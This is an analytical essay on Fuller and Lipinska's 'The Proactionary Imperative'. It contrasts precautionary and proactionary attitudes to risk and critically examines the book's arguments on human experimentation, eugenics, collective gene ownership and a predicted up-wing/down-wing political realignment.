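# Steve Fuller and Veronika Lipinska's "The Proactionary Imperative" and its view of risk

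## The book and its two attitudes to risk

*The Proactionary Imperative* (2014), by Steve Fuller and Veronika Lipinska, is a short book about transhumanism, the movement to use technology to take human beings beyond their biological limits. Fuller is a sociologist at the University of Warwick, and Lipinska was in its law department when the book came out. They argue that people and governments should treat risk as an opportunity, and that humanity improves by experimenting on itself. The book is the last of Fuller's three on what he calls "Humanity 2.0", after *Humanity 2.0* (2011) and *Preparing for Life in Humanity 2.0* (2012).

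Fuller's field is social epistemology, the study of how people ought to organise the pursuit of knowledge, and he founded its first journal in 1987. Lipinska works on legal and social theory, particularly how present policy affects future generations, according to the Lifeboat Foundation's *Veronika Lipinska, LLM*. Their 153-page book has four chapters and a manifesto. The first chapter presents the split between "precautionary" and "proactionary" attitudes to risk as the defining political divide of the century. The next three chapters cover theology, eugenics, and law and politics. These chapters and the manifesto all rely on the contrast drawn in the first.

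### The precautionary principle

The precautionary principle is the rule that uncertain but serious harm is reason enough to restrict an innovation. It seems to come from a German legal idea, the *Vorsorgeprinzip* (roughly, the principle of foresight), and it has no single wording. The Rio Declaration of 1992 contains a mild version, under which governments may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. The Wingspread Declaration of 1998 is stronger because it applies even when the threatened harm is not serious, does not require measures to be cost-effective, and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity.

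The European Union has gone furthest in building the precautionary principle into law, but its version is far from a ban on whatever nobody has proved safe. *Knowledge kills action*, a 2014 essay by the American science policy scholars Holbrook and Briggle, describes how the European Commission explained its practice in 2000. Officials must first identify a possible harm and find that science cannot yet settle how likely it is. Whether to invoke the principle is then an openly political decision. If officials do invoke it, their measures must be proportionate and consistent, treat similar firms alike, and take account of costs and benefits. Officials must also keep following the science.

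Fuller and Lipinska still regard the precautionary principle as the wrong starting point. In passages quoted in Scalambrino's (2014) review, *Steve Fuller, Veronika Lipinska*, they call it a "normative anchor" for EU legislation and give two reasons for its influence. It already had standing in international environmental law, and it suits the usual picture of the welfare state as a protector of people rather than a promoter of them. Together, they say, these create a presumption that policymakers should ask "who will be harmed before who will benefit", however many people are on either side. According to David and Meredith's *Review of Steve Fuller and Veronika Lipinska The Proactionary Imperative*, defenders of EU research funding reply that its programmes already concentrate on removing barriers to innovation. That reply has some force against the charge that Europe holds back its own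 research, but it doesn't address the complaint about legal presumptions, because a government can fund a technology generously and still make its inventors prove it harmless.

### Max More's alternative

The rival principle arose from a dispute in American bioethics. In 2003 President George W. Bush's Council on Bioethics issued *Beyond Therapy*, a report on using biotechnology for ends other than healing. The Extropy Institute, a transhumanist organisation, called the report ultraconservative and announced an online "Vital Progress Summit" for the second half of February 2004. In its *Artists for Smart Biotechnology! Press Release* (2004), the institute promised a "ProActionary Statement" against both the report and the precautionary principle.

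In *The Proactionary Principle*, the philosopher Max More starts from the value of people's freedom to innovate and infers that those who would restrict it bear the burden of proof. They must also count the restriction's opportunity cost, meaning the benefits it would prevent. More would consider a restriction only where a harm is both reasonably probable and severe, and the restriction must be proportionate to that harm. For technologies with mixed effects, he prefers compensation and repair to prohibition.

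More argues that people who apply the precautionary principle picture the worst outcome of acting and assume that nothing bad follows from holding back. He gives the example of campaigners who feared cancer from traces of pesticides on food but seem never to have asked whether restricting pesticides would raise cancer rates. This criticism is fair, but More also attacks a version of the principle that would forbid any new technology until science proved that it could do no harm, and he attributes this version to nobody. Much of his attack applies far better to that version than to the Rio Declaration or the Commission's procedure.

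Max More's proactionary rule is less daring than its reputation suggests. Under it, decision makers should prefer the measure with the highest "expectation value" and give irreversible harms priority over temporary ones. The 2005 version of *The Proactionary Principle* adds that they should hear all affected parties and set a date to review the decision.

### What Fuller and Lipinska make of it

In the book, precautionary policymakers try to prevent the worst possible outcome, and proactionary ones try to promote the best available opportunity. Holbrook and Briggle match the first aim to *maximin* and the second to *maximax*, two rules from decision theory. Someone following maximin chooses the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad, while someone following maximax chooses the option whose best possible outcome is best. Neither rule depends on how likely the outcomes are.

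The two attitudes also differ on loss. Fuller said in an interview after the book appeared, published in two parts by the Breakthrough Institute, an American environmental think tank, that precautionaries tend to see irreversible loss where proactionaries think about compensation for damages. Here he departs from More, who gives irreversible harm special weight. Yet Fuller does not dismiss irreversibility. Asked about biodiversity in the Breakthrough Institute's *The Rise of the Up-Wingers Part One* (2014), he accepted the extinction of species provided that people keep the genetic material and can bring the species back. That condition matters because precautionaries worry least about losses that people can undo.

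The two attitudes also differ on the burden of proof. Fuller put this most plainly in March 2013, in emails that Briggle, Fuller and colleagues (2013) published in *Exchange on Holbrook and Briggle's "Knowing and Acting"*. His example was fracking, the injection of fluid at high pressure to release oil and gas from rock. The question is whether a judge presumes that fracking is bad until its backers show that the damage will be minimal, or good until its opponents show that damage is probable.

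By 2014 Fuller ranked the proactionary principle above precaution. In the Breakthrough Institute's *The Rise of the Up-Wingers Part Two*, he proposed that it should govern innovation generally, with precaution as a "side constraint" that its supporters must justify case by case. He called this roughly the opposite of the arrangement in EU legislation. The term "side constraint" may mislead readers of moral philosophy, where it usually means a limit that no amount of benefit can override. Fuller uses it for something weaker, an exception available to those who can prove they need it.

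### A worked example

"Embracing risk" can mean different things, and a numerical example can help separate them. Suppose an innovation has a 90% chance of bringing society 100 units of benefit and a 10% chance of doing 300 units of harm, while doing nothing yields zero.

A worst-case rule such as maximin rejects the innovation, since −300 is worse than zero. Expected value, which multiplies each outcome by its probability and adds up the results, favours it:

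0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 300 = 90 − 30 = +60

Someone following maximax also accepts the gamble, because 100 beats zero. The case therefore distinguishes a worst-case thinker from the other two, but not those two from each other. Swapping the odds does. With a 10% chance of gaining 100 and a 90% chance of losing 300, the expected value falls to −260, so anyone weighing costs and benefits refuses. Someone following maximax still accepts, since the best outcome is still 100. If the alternative to the original gamble is a guaranteed 70, someone weighing costs and benefits takes the 70, but someone who seeks risk for its own sake may hold out for the 100.

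The example also shows that the burden of proof can decide whether an innovation proceeds, even when the evidence is the same and nobody loves or hates risk. With these stakes, the innovation breaks even when the chance of the loss is 25%. Suppose the experts can say only that the chance is between 10% and 40%, so neither the inventors nor their opponents can show whether it is above or below 25%. The innovation then stops if the inventors carry the burden of proof and proceeds if the opponents do.

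Most of Fuller's arguments support weighing risks against benefits. He wants the losses caused by restraint to be counted, and he told the Breakthrough Institute that laboratory work, simulations and clinical trials can never replace what people learn by intervening in the real world. An expected-value calculation can include the value of that learning. But Fuller's *In Praise of Precipitatory Governance as a (Meta-)Principle of Responsible Innovation* (2018), which takes its title from policy that assumes some harm will happen and plans to draw the most good from it, calls the proactionary attitude "risk-seeking". An example he gave the Breakthrough Institute also goes beyond weighing. He said that boosters of engineering "megaprojects" overestimate the benefits and underestimate the costs, that the exaggerated benefits make up for the costs, and that projects get built which correct estimates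 might have stopped. But correct estimates would already favour every project worth building, so the extra projects that get through on bad estimates are the ones an honest calculation would have rejected. Some of those may turn out well by luck or through unforeseen benefits, but counting on that means favouring risk itself.

### The argument from opportunity cost

Fuller gave this argument its fullest form in 2018, in his own name rather than the book's. It runs as follows.

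1. Every policy has costs, including a policy of restraint. A ban on genetically modified organisms, or a limit on carbon emissions, forgoes some development of science and technology.
2. The harm that a restriction prevents is a counterfactual: it would have happened in a world that did not come about.
3. The harm done by failing to develop a technology is a counterfactual too.
4. So the two are "equally speculative".
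5. People nonetheless treat the prevented harm as more real, perhaps because it is tied to an action somebody visibly took. This is a bias, and it favours precaution.

He concludes that humanity should count the benefits it forgoes alongside the harms it prevents. He finds support in the law of negligence, which holds people responsible for what they failed to do.

The first premise is sound and does not depend on transhumanism. Holbrook and Briggle cite the legal scholar Cass Sunstein on the "drug lag", in which strict testing protects patients from bad medicines but also keeps good ones from them. A rule against creating risks would therefore forbid both strict and lax regulation.

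The problem is in step 4, because two claims can both be counterfactual and have very different evidence behind them. If a chemical has caused tumours in test animals at doses close to what people would eat, a regulator has decent grounds for estimating how much illness a ban will prevent. An estimate of what some future chemist would have invented using the same compound is mostly guesswork. In other cases the reverse is true. Epidemiologists can estimate the harm from delaying a vaccine against a known disease, while the feared side effect may be pure conjecture. The conclusion therefore holds only without the word "equally". Decision makers should count the losses on both sides, but weight each by the evidence for it. This supports More's instructions to decision makers more than it supports a standing presumption in favour of the new.

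### The steady-state argument and genetically modified crops

Fuller's other main argument, which he made to the Breakthrough Institute, is that the precautionary principle treats the environment as a steady state. He traces this habit to the scientific forestry of the early nineteenth century, which held that each generation should leave the next about as many trees as it had inherited. He says this presumes that our successors will mainly want what we had, which he calls patronising. In his account, most innovation arose where a new generation found its resources too small for its needs. He argues that species and environments change anyway, so a society that refuses to change risks extinction, and that minimising risk therefore stunts the capacity for self-improvement.

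The point about change is a good objection to treating the present state of nature as the standard of safety. The forestry example is weaker. Heirs to a standing forest can keep it or sell the timber and build laboratories, so they have more choices than heirs to bare ground. The maxim therefore respects heirs' unknown wishes better than Fuller allows. The claim about scarcity relies on shortages that people overcame through invention and omits those that simply left them poor. The Commission's procedure also doesn't require a steady state, because it starts from a particular suspected harm, which a changing environment can suffer as easily as a stable one.

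Fuller applies this reasoning to genetically modified crops. He calls attempts to keep such organisms out of the food system "virtually superstitious". He argues that farmers have been altering the genes of other species by selective breeding since the dawn of civilisation, and that the only difference now is that people understand the genetics and can monitor the results better. Since humanity did so well when it knew comparatively little, he reasons, it should do better with this knowledge. In 2004, More had warned that applying the precautionary principle widely would be disastrous for countries that need modified crops or pesticides to feed their people.

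The breeding comparison refutes the idea that altering a crop's genes is dangerous merely because it is unnatural. It is a weaker answer to someone worried that a new trait in one particular modified plant might spread irreversibly into wild relatives, since the good record of thousands of older varieties is only indirect evidence about that plant. In the same interview, Fuller described experiments, simulations and trials, for technologies that combine several sciences, as "embodied speculation backed by the power of the state". This is hard to reconcile with his confidence, because much of the superior genetic knowledge that is supposed to reassure us comes from experiments and trials. If they are reliable enough to justify planting, they are also worth requiring beforehand, and the remaining dispute is over how many to require and who pays for them.

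### Do the two principles converge?

Holbrook and Briggle see the precautionary and proactionary principles as lying on a single spectrum. The extremes are caricatures, they point out, since nobody proposes to release wholly unknown chemicals or to halt all industry. Max More wants some assessment before action and allows restriction where harm is probable and severe, which leaves plenty of room for interpretation. The precautionary principle calls for research that turns vague uncertainty into measurable risk. Holbrook and Briggle think the useful questions are practical: who funds the studies, how much evidence is enough, and who answers for the damage.

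They add that either principle can serve as a mask. For an environmentalist the worst outcome of fracking is pollution, and for an investor it is a lost return, so both can call themselves precautionary while demanding opposite policies.

In the 2013 emails, Lipinska replied that they had reduced precaution to a tool of inquiry, when it also contains a value judgement about what risk is and how much of it is acceptable. Fuller went further, saying that the difference concerns what a human being is for. In his view, precautionaries see people as part of a larger whole called nature, while proactionaries think that nature has no meaning until people give it one. Briggle accepted that these are two real outlooks but denied that an outlook translates into a formula for making policy.

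Holbrook and Briggle are right about the overlap, but fracking, their main example, shows its limits. When they wrote, Texas and Pennsylvania were letting companies drill and dealing with problems as they arose, while New York had suspended fracking until impact studies were done. All three states were weighing risks, yet the results were opposite. When there isn't enough evidence to decide, as in the example with the 25% threshold, the outcome depends on the presumption.

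Fuller could have based his reply on that. In 2018 he acknowledged that the two positions had developed in relation to each other, and that Holbrook and Briggle doubted whether they were absolute opposites. But he wrote that he would keep treating them as opposites for "normative clarity". He was choosing how to present the two positions, not disputing their convergence, and the choice weakens his case. If the proactionary attitude is the pure opposite of caution, it is risk-seeking, and someone who holds it would take the gamble even at a 90% chance of losing 300. The version that withstands criticism is a rule about who must prove what, which people who dislike risk could also accept.

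## Humanity as an experiment, and who bears the harm

The case for experimenting on people rests on four claims, some from the book and some from Fuller alone. The first is that humans, unlike other animals, take calculated risks. The second is that human minds are enough like God's to understand nature and remake it. The third is that laboratories cannot supply all the knowledge that progress needs, so people must get the rest by acting in the real world. The fourth is that people therefore have a right, and perhaps a duty, to take part in experiments on themselves.

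Fuller (2014), in *Towards a Proactionary Welfare State*, credits the first claim to Max More and says that calculated risk-taking let our species dominate the planet in a short time. That may be so, but the evidence comes only from the groups that survived. It shows that risk-taking can succeed, but because it leaves out the groups that gambled and died out, we can't use it to tell how often.

### Playing God

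The second claim goes back to John Duns Scotus, a Franciscan philosopher who died in 1308. Fuller and Lipinska say that Aristotle equated the possible with what usually happens in nature, and that Scotus widened it to anything people can conceive without contradiction. He also separated God's attributes, such as unlimited power and knowledge, from God himself, so people could think of their own powers as smaller amounts of the same attributes. Fuller and Lipinska add two ideas from Augustine, that God can create any conceivable world and that he made humans in his image. They write that it is "easy to conclude" from these ideas that people are obliged to explore possibilities that nobody has yet realised.

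If God is free to create any conceivable world, he is also free not to, and a being made in his image would presumably share that freedom. Such a being could also resemble God and still fall far short of him. Scalambrino describes a 2012 talk in which Fuller discussed a related worry, that people might solve nature's mysteries one at a time without grasping how their discoveries affect the wider ecology. A creature with some of God's power and much less of his foresight has good reason to be careful. David and Meredith add that Western Christianity offers several ways of being god, including one in which humans are stewards of nature, so none of them is "imperative".

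A reader who doesn't share the religious premise can still accept much of this. Scotus's point about possibility is a logical one, and the success of physics and genetics is enough evidence that people can understand nature. But without the premise there is no obligation to change human nature, because being able to change it is not in itself a reason to do so.

As a secular substitute, Fuller argues that successful innovations benefit other people more than the innovator, so everyone alive owes a debt to earlier risk-takers and should act as if worthy of the gift. This is a reasonable argument from fairness, since someone who relies on medicines tested on other people shouldn't refuse every burden in turn. But people can repay such a debt by paying taxes, giving blood or sharing their medical records. Fuller wants "comparable levels of risk-taking" to those of our ancestors, with better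 monitoring and compensation, though he admits that their experiments were often violent. It is odd to use a debt to people who were harmed against their will as a reason to run the same level of risk again.

### What only the real world can teach

Fuller told the Breakthrough Institute that he has doubts about laboratory tests because combined technologies bring together variables that researchers normally study apart. He is right that some harms show up only in wide use. If a drug causes a serious reaction in one patient in 50,000, a trial with 3,000 patients has only about a 6% chance of including such a case. Regulators monitor medicines after approving them for this reason. But the same arithmetic is a reason to release a technology in stages, since the trial will catch the common harms while few people are exposed. Real-world use also reveals little unless someone sets it up as an experiment.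 If everyone adopts an enhancement at once and heart disease then rises, there is no group without the enhancement to compare them with.

Fuller and Lipinska move from the need for such knowledge to a "right" or "duty" to take part in science. A right means that nobody may stop a willing person, and in the book it guards citizens against being "(paternalistically) shielded from opportunities", whereas a duty means that unwilling people may not simply refuse and so are no longer volunteers. Human rights law already contains a gentler right to science, which people can enjoy without ever being research subjects. According to *Anticipation in the biosciences and the human right to science*, it covers access to scientific knowledge and to the products of science, such as vaccines, along with the means to become a critical and responsible citizen.

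Fuller's comments on Facebook suggest how he would apply the idea. The company had altered the news feeds of about 700,000 users to study their emotions, which caused a scandal when it became known. Fuller thought the problem was mainly rhetorical. He guessed that most users would welcome such research if the company told them plainly that they could use the results themselves. He may be right, but Facebook could have found out by asking users before it ran the study.

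### The gambler who "loses affordably"

In the same 2014 essay, Fuller compares humanity to a seasoned gambler who keeps raising the stakes but "loses affordably", and who studies each loss for clues about the next bet. Raising the stakes and losing affordably can conflict. Suppose the gambler can repeatedly make an even-money bet with a 60% chance of winning. If he stakes everything each time, his purse grows by 20% a round on average, but his chance of having any money left after ten rounds is about 0.6%. If he stakes a fifth of his purse each time, he never loses everything, and his purse typically grows by about 2% a round, so his bets grow too. The image is therefore coherent as long as the stakes grow no faster than the purse and no single bet could end the species.

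The problem with treating humanity as a single gambler is that individuals bear the losses. If ten of 1,000 volunteers die testing an enhancement that later benefits millions of people, humanity can absorb the loss, but those ten people have lost everything.

Fuller told the Breakthrough Institute that the book opens by comparing the psychology of modern progress to a pyramid scheme, in which each person's success depends on recruiting others to push the scheme forward. He conceded that the same psychology lay behind the global financial crash, but said that over longer periods it had also vindicated the proactionary principle. However, a pyramid scheme benefits early members at the expense of later ones, whereas risky medical research usually benefits later patients at the expense of the earliest participants, who may not live to see the results.

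### Volunteers

The proposal closest to ordinary medicine is to let people volunteer for riskier research. Scientific American's *Steve Fuller and the Value of Intellectual Provocation*, a blog post about a talk Fuller gave in New Jersey, reports that he called for looser ethical restrictions so that people could join dangerous enhancement experiments. The blogger enjoyed the talk but was not persuaded. In a Guardian essay, Fuller considered "seasteading", or building settlements at sea. On boats, vetted people would contract privately to run or join experiments too risky for normal approval. He added that the project would meet its scientific aims only if all the results, good or bad, became public. That condition is sound, and risk-takers need it too, because nobody can learn from a failure that a company has hidden.

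Ordinary research ethics, by contrast, holds that a research subject's interests always come before those of science and society. Różyńska (2021) defends this rule in *Taking the principle of the primacy of the human being seriously*. Most international standards give it a central place, although some critics call it "a vacuous figure of speech". Fuller's best reply would be that competent adults may set their own interests aside. Most countries let people climb Everest, for example, though this benefits others less than research does.

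The bioethicist Carl Elliott asked who would take the risks, and under what circumstances. In a review that Scalambrino quotes, Elliott found little evidence that Fuller and Lipinska knew how their plans might sound to disabled people or ethnic minorities. He pointed to the Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service watched syphilis run its course in hundreds of Black men from 1932 to 1972, deceived them about their condition and withheld penicillin after it had become the standard treatment. He also pointed to the Nuremberg Code, the rules for human experiments that American judges issued in 1947 when they convicted Nazi doctors.

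Fuller's volunteers would know what they were joining, so his proposal would not permit another Tuskegee. Elliott's question still matters, because requiring consent doesn't determine who volunteers. A large payment for a dangerous trial will tempt someone who is behind on the rent far more than the investor who stands to profit. David and Meredith similarly object that Fuller and Lipinska would let everyone steer research by investing money or their own biology, however unequally informed they are. The Nuremberg Code contains a better safeguard than vetting. It forbids experiments that researchers expect to kill or disable, "except, perhaps," where the experimenting doctors also serve as subjects. Fuller's boats could require the same of their organisers, whose willingness to take part would show how much risk they thought worth taking.

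Thomas (2024) argues in *The Politics and Ethics of Transhumanism* that transhumanists, especially the libertarians among them, stress individual choice, which lets them hold individuals responsible when an enhancement goes wrong. Fuller and Lipinska reject purely libertarian transhumanism, but Fuller writes in his essay that proactionaries want a world in which "people are not protected from the worst consequences of their actions". When a trial goes wrong, the consequences follow from the researchers' actions at least as much as from the volunteer's.

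Rick Searle, who reviewed the book in Utopia or Dystopia's *God's a Hedge fund Manager, and I'm a Lab Rat*, says Fuller assumes that looser rules would speed up medicine without showing it. If weak rules on human experiments produced rapid progress, Searle argues, the Soviet Union or China should have been among the most medically advanced countries in the world. The comparison is rough, since those countries also differed from the West in wealth and politics, but it is enough to show that the case is unproven. The drug lag doesn't prove it either, because it concerns how much testing a drug needs before sale, not the rules that protect people in trials. Loosening those protections might slow research down if fewer people then trusted it enough to enrol.

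Recruitment policy also cannot ensure that everyone exposed to a new technology has volunteered. Nobody could, for example, get consent from everyone who might one day encounter a modified organism. *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* treats the introduction of a new technology as an experiment on society, and finds informed consent too narrow a test because the individual subjects are often hard to identify and the risks may be unknown.

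The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson has proposed a test that can cover such cases. *Gain-of-Function Research* quotes him as saying that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk, which others may override only if the exposure is part of an equitable system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. Drivers endanger pedestrians, for example, but nearly everyone gains from living in a society with roads. This test suits the experiment thesis better than the gambler analogy does, because it considers whether each person exposed to the risk benefits. Under this test, the book's argument depends on its plans for compensation and shared ownership.

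### Compensation and honour

Fuller accepts that people will suffer harm. He told the Breakthrough Institute that we improve on the past by getting clearer about what counts as "adequate compensation" for the inevitable errors, not by minimising risk. He also criticised fellow transhumanists for presenting speculative treatments as a small step beyond routine medicine, which makes them seem to be playing down the danger.

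*A comparative study on the governance approaches for biotechnological risks* classifies the proactionary principle as laissez-faire. The label fits Fuller poorly, because reliable compensation requires extensive regulation. An enhancement might cause cancer twenty years later, when the company that sold it no longer exists. To guarantee payment, a government would have to make developers insure their subjects in advance. Insurers would want evidence about the danger before setting a price, and most of that evidence would come from the laboratory work and trials that Fuller regards as speculation.

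Money cannot compensate the dead, so Fuller relies here on his claim that the value of life is "not reducible to living it". He asks people to treat everything they value as negotiable, including their own lives, and would reward risk-takers by keeping their spirit alive through their legacy. Searle reports that the book would honour those who sacrifice themselves for transhumanist innovation much as countries honour soldiers.

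The premise is partly true. Plenty of people care more about their children or their work than about their own survival, and a society that put saving lives above everything else would have to ban cars. But people make these judgements about their own lives, and it doesn't follow that a government should plan around their willingness to die. The comparison with soldiers is also a warning, because governments have conscripted the soldiers they later honoured, and medals cost them less than pensions. A posthumous honour counts for little by Hansson's test, unless the dead person wanted it more than the years they lost.

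Fuller also argues that values adapt. Opponents of the motor car were right that it would pollute the air and cut people off from nature, he says, but later generations came to prize speed and convenience, while catalytic converters and tighter pollution laws dealt with the worst of the damage. This approval came from a different generation than the one that breathed the fumes. By this standard, almost any innovation would eventually pass if the survivors got used to it. The repair he describes also came partly from laws that restricted the car.

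### Eugenics

Francis Galton coined the word "eugenics" in the late nineteenth century for the improvement of human heredity. Fuller and Lipinska call his project humanity's "coming of age". They argue that people had long bred animals and plants on purpose, while their own breeding followed the customs of inheritance law, which passed property down family lines. Eugenics was meant to make people take responsibility for what they were producing. "Yes, this is eugenics," Fuller and Lipinska say of their own programme, in a passage that Scalambrino quotes. They distinguish it from the old authoritarian kind run by the state and from a free market in which anyone may design a baby.

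Fuller and Lipinska return to turning points in history to pursue the alternatives that were not taken. In *Proactionary Biology*, the chapter on eugenics, they write that history should reveal where "what now appears inevitable was merely optional". For eugenics, they want to recover what Searle describes as its progressive and liberal side. But progressives have already tried eugenics. Many American progressives supported the state laws under which doctors sterilised some 60,000 people, and Sweden sterilised a similar number under laws that its Social Democratic governments had introduced. To recover a liberal eugenics, one would have to explain why liberals turned to coercion last time and what would stop them now.

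Scalambrino defends the book as a response to eugenics that is already under way. On this reading, Fuller and Lipinska think some kind of eugenics is inevitable and are asking for the best kind. If parents and companies are going to select genes anyway, that is a strong reason to govern the practice with public rules, but no reason to promote it. The appeal to inevitability also fits badly with a chapter whose point is that things that look inevitable often aren't.

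Searle's other two objections are stronger. He says Fuller and Lipinska never really discuss protections for children, which is strange given that eugenics has always been about reproduction. A child cannot volunteer for a change made before birth, so the defence from consent does not apply. The gambler comparison is also weaker here, because the full results of a heritable change take a lifetime to appear, and by then other parents may have made the same change many times.

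The second objection is that genes are complicated. Searle cites Ramez Naam, a writer who favours enhancement, for the point that thousands of genes influence a trait such as intelligence, so no single change does much and any change may have side effects. His example is that raising intelligence this way might increase the risk of schizophrenia, but later large studies have mostly linked the variants for higher intelligence with a slightly lower risk. If anything, this correction supports the general point that genes are complicated. Fuller and Lipinska concede that putting genetics into practice has proved "trickier than first supposed". Correcting a single gene that causes a severe disease is much easier to justify, as Searle allows.

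### Hedgenetics

Hedgenetics is the book's proposed legal scheme in which groups own their shared genes collectively and have a duty to look after them. The name comes from hedge funds, in which one investment offsets possible losses on another. Fuller and Lipinska worry that a company can patent a gene and shut out the people it came from. They would instead use patents to prevent this, with society deciding who may hold one and on what terms.

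Sclerosteosis shows how this might work. In this rare inherited disease, found mostly among Afrikaners in South Africa, the bones keep thickening until they press on the nerves and the brain. The cause is a fault in the gene for a protein that slows bone growth. Knowing this, drug companies developed romosozumab, which strengthens the bones of people with osteoporosis by blocking the same protein. A fault that had only harmed the families who carried it thus led to a valuable treatment for other people.

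Under hedgenetics, the families could form a body that owned the rights to the gene. Companies would need a licence to use it, and the families could charge for the licence, spend the income on surgery for their members and insist on research into their disease. The gene's value to others would then offset, or hedge, part of the harm it does to its carriers. The families' duty of stewardship might include keeping samples safe and deciding who may study them.

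The scheme addresses a real problem. *Gene Stewards* describes companies and research institutions that make people waive property rights over their genetic material, then use it for purposes those people never heard about. Simana (2023), in *Genetic Property Governance*, criticises American law for allowing only one owner of a person's genome, which ignores the interests of relatives and larger groups. But collective ownership creates its own conflicts. A cousin who carries the gene may want nothing to do with the scheme, even though every study of the family reveals something about her. A baby born with the gene would have duties from birth.

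The law would also have to change, because in 2013 the US Supreme Court ruled that nobody can patent a natural human gene merely by isolating it. Fuller and Lipinska object that without patents there is no law to invoke when someone abuses a gene. But a legislature can forbid an abuse without creating an owner. Many countries punish the trade in kidneys, for example, even though they let nobody patent one. Scalambrino warns that if a country first allows gene patents and then fails to agree on collective ownership, people will have become capital without owning any of it.

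The journal *Sociology* ran a symposium on the book, with reviews by Hauskeller (2015), Chernilo (2016), and David and Meredith. David and Meredith found a paradox in the scheme. They ask why a gene should count as intellectual property at all if collective ownership puts it straight into the public domain to keep companies from enclosing it. A ban on gene patents would have the same effect. Fuller and Lipinska could answer that a group of carriers is not the whole public and may charge outsiders. But then the group holds a monopoly, and it could refuse a licence or overcharge just as a company might.

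The sclerosteosis families could get some of the benefits by contract, by refusing to give samples to any company that would not share its income. But a contract binds only the company that signs it, and a rival could use the published sequence without paying. Ownership would bind the rival too, along with any university laboratory looking for a cure.

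## From left and right to up and down: the predicted political realignment

Only a legislature could create hedgenetics, and in 2014 no major party was asking for anything like it. Fuller and Lipinska predict a political change that might create support for it. They expect the divide between left and right to turn 90 degrees, separating up-wingers, who seek to overcome natural limits through technology, from down-wingers, who want people to respect those limits.

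### The 90-degree turn

The terms come from Fereidoun Esfandiary, an Iranian futurist who renamed himself FM-2030 because he hoped to turn 100 in that year. He died in 2000, and the Alcor foundation in Arizona keeps his body frozen in case someone can one day revive him. In *Up/Down Politics and Techno-Human Relations*, Thomas quotes FM-2030's 1973 manifesto, whose up-wingers "accept no human predicament as permanent". If the earth became overpopulated, for example, people would settle elsewhere in space. FM-2030 counted conservatives, liberals and left-wing radicals as "down" because they all tried to improve life within limits he thought people could abolish.

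Fuller kept the names but changed who belongs where. He set out the forecast in a journal article in 2012 and shortened it for general readers the same year. Fuller (2012), in *The Future of Ideological Conflict*, an essay for Project Syndicate, starts with the French National Assembly of 1789, where supporters of king and Church sat to the president's right and their opponents to the left. He argues that each side has since become an uneasy alliance. The right contains traditionalists, who look to the past, and libertarians, who look to a future with less government. The left contains communitarians, who build politics up from local ties, and technocrats, who want experts to direct it from the top. Each alliance then splits, and the halves pair off differently:

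| | Become down-wingers | Become up-wingers |
|---|---|---|
| From the right | Traditionalists | Libertarians |
| From the left | Communitarians | Technocrats |

In the essay, the down-wingers want fewer people, each with less impact on the planet. The up-wingers would let the population grow indefinitely, as a series of "experiments in living", and their state would behave like "a venture capitalist writ large".

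Fuller offered falling turnout in most democracies as a sign that the old divide was weakening. In the United States, at least, that trend reversed. The 2020 presidential election had the highest turnout in over a century, and nearly all voters chose one of the two old parties. In 2014 Fuller told the Breakthrough Institute that the realignment was already beginning, and cited Pope Francis's environmentalism, which he thought looked progressive but aimed to restore a supposed natural order.

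### A welfare state for risk-takers

Technocrats belong in Fuller's up-wing because he is not a free-market transhumanist. According to David and Meredith, most transhumanists believe that free markets already remove the need for politics to distribute anything, but Fuller and Lipinska disagree. Fuller wants to keep the welfare state and change its purpose.

He blames its present purpose on the philosopher John Rawls. Rawls asked what rules people would choose for a society if they did not know their own place in it, and concluded that they would make the worst position as good as possible. Fuller objects that this bases our thinking about uncertainty on fear rather than hope. Suppose one society gives everyone an income of 50, while another gives nine people in ten 100 and the tenth person 40. Under Rawls's rule, people would choose the first, though the second offers 94 on average and many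 people would take that chance. But if the tenth person gets nothing and starves, choosing the first society no longer looks timid, even though the average in the second is still 90, because people have only one life and can't recover from a bad outcome by trying again.

Fuller also misdescribes Rawls's politics when he says Rawls thought the welfare state was the form of government best equipped to deliver justice. Rawls came to reject the capitalist welfare state because it leaves most property in a few hands and then tops up the incomes of those who lose out. He preferred to spread property and education widely from the start, which is closer to Fuller's aim of preparing people to seize opportunities.

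For a better model, Fuller goes back to the Fabians, British socialists who favoured gradual reform guided by experts, and to their American counterparts. He told the Breakthrough Institute that American government had gone through three proactionary periods. The Progressives brought in antitrust laws and a national income tax, and conserved natural resources to use them efficiently. The New Deal of the 1930s extended federal control over finance and labour relations. The Great Society of the 1960s experimented openly on the population, for example by busing children to distant schools to mix classes and races. Fuller says readers may take the book's last chapter as proposing a fourth period.

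These governments were ambitious, but they were also often precautionary. In 1938, after a medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed about 100 people, President Roosevelt signed a law requiring manufacturers to show that a new drug was safe before they sold it. The New Deal put the burden of proof on the innovator, an arrangement Fuller wants to reverse.

Fuller argues that the welfare state went wrong during the Cold War, when it began to stabilise poor people's fortunes without necessarily improving them. By the 1980s, he says, its defenders cared mainly about income inequality. He would return to equality of opportunity, which means removing unearned advantages and letting results differ. Enhancement makes that harder, because parents who do well could buy better genes for their children, and one generation's results would become the next generation's unearned advantages. Fuller sees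 part of this danger. He said that the book's worldview could unleash new forms of inequality, and that the fate of people who choose to remain unenhanced was the one to watch.

Fuller's proactionary welfare state would "democratise" the attitude of the entrepreneur. He says only entrepreneurs currently have licence to take risks openly, and wonders whether prior wealth explains their confidence. It probably explains much of it, since people with savings can afford to fail. A safety net lets people without savings do the same. More unemployed people in France started businesses after they were allowed to fall back on their benefits if the business failed. Fuller calls the safety net a public relations device that misrepresents what welfare states were for, and says it needs rethinking. But a safety net is the most obvious way to let ordinary people gamble and "lose affordably", as he wants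 them to.

### What would count against the forecast

Fuller gives no date for the realignment, so a delay would not prove him wrong. But he does predict who will side with whom, and that can turn out false. If he is right, people's views about technological limits should come to predict their votes better than their views about tax and public spending. Traditionalists and communitarians should support the same candidates, and libertarians and technocrats should support the rivals. Both sides must also be sizeable, because nearly everyone coming to distrust a technology would not create a new political divide.

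Fuller himself doubted that up-wing politics would win elections, telling the Breakthrough Institute that getting elites to write a manifesto would be easier than winning votes with it. He said that progressive technocrats depend on trade unions, citing President Obama's rescue of the car industry, which he attributed to the 2012 election. Fuller would have let the industry fail and accepted the job losses to give public and private investors a reason to fund electric cars. Few technocrats seem likely to win office by promising that.

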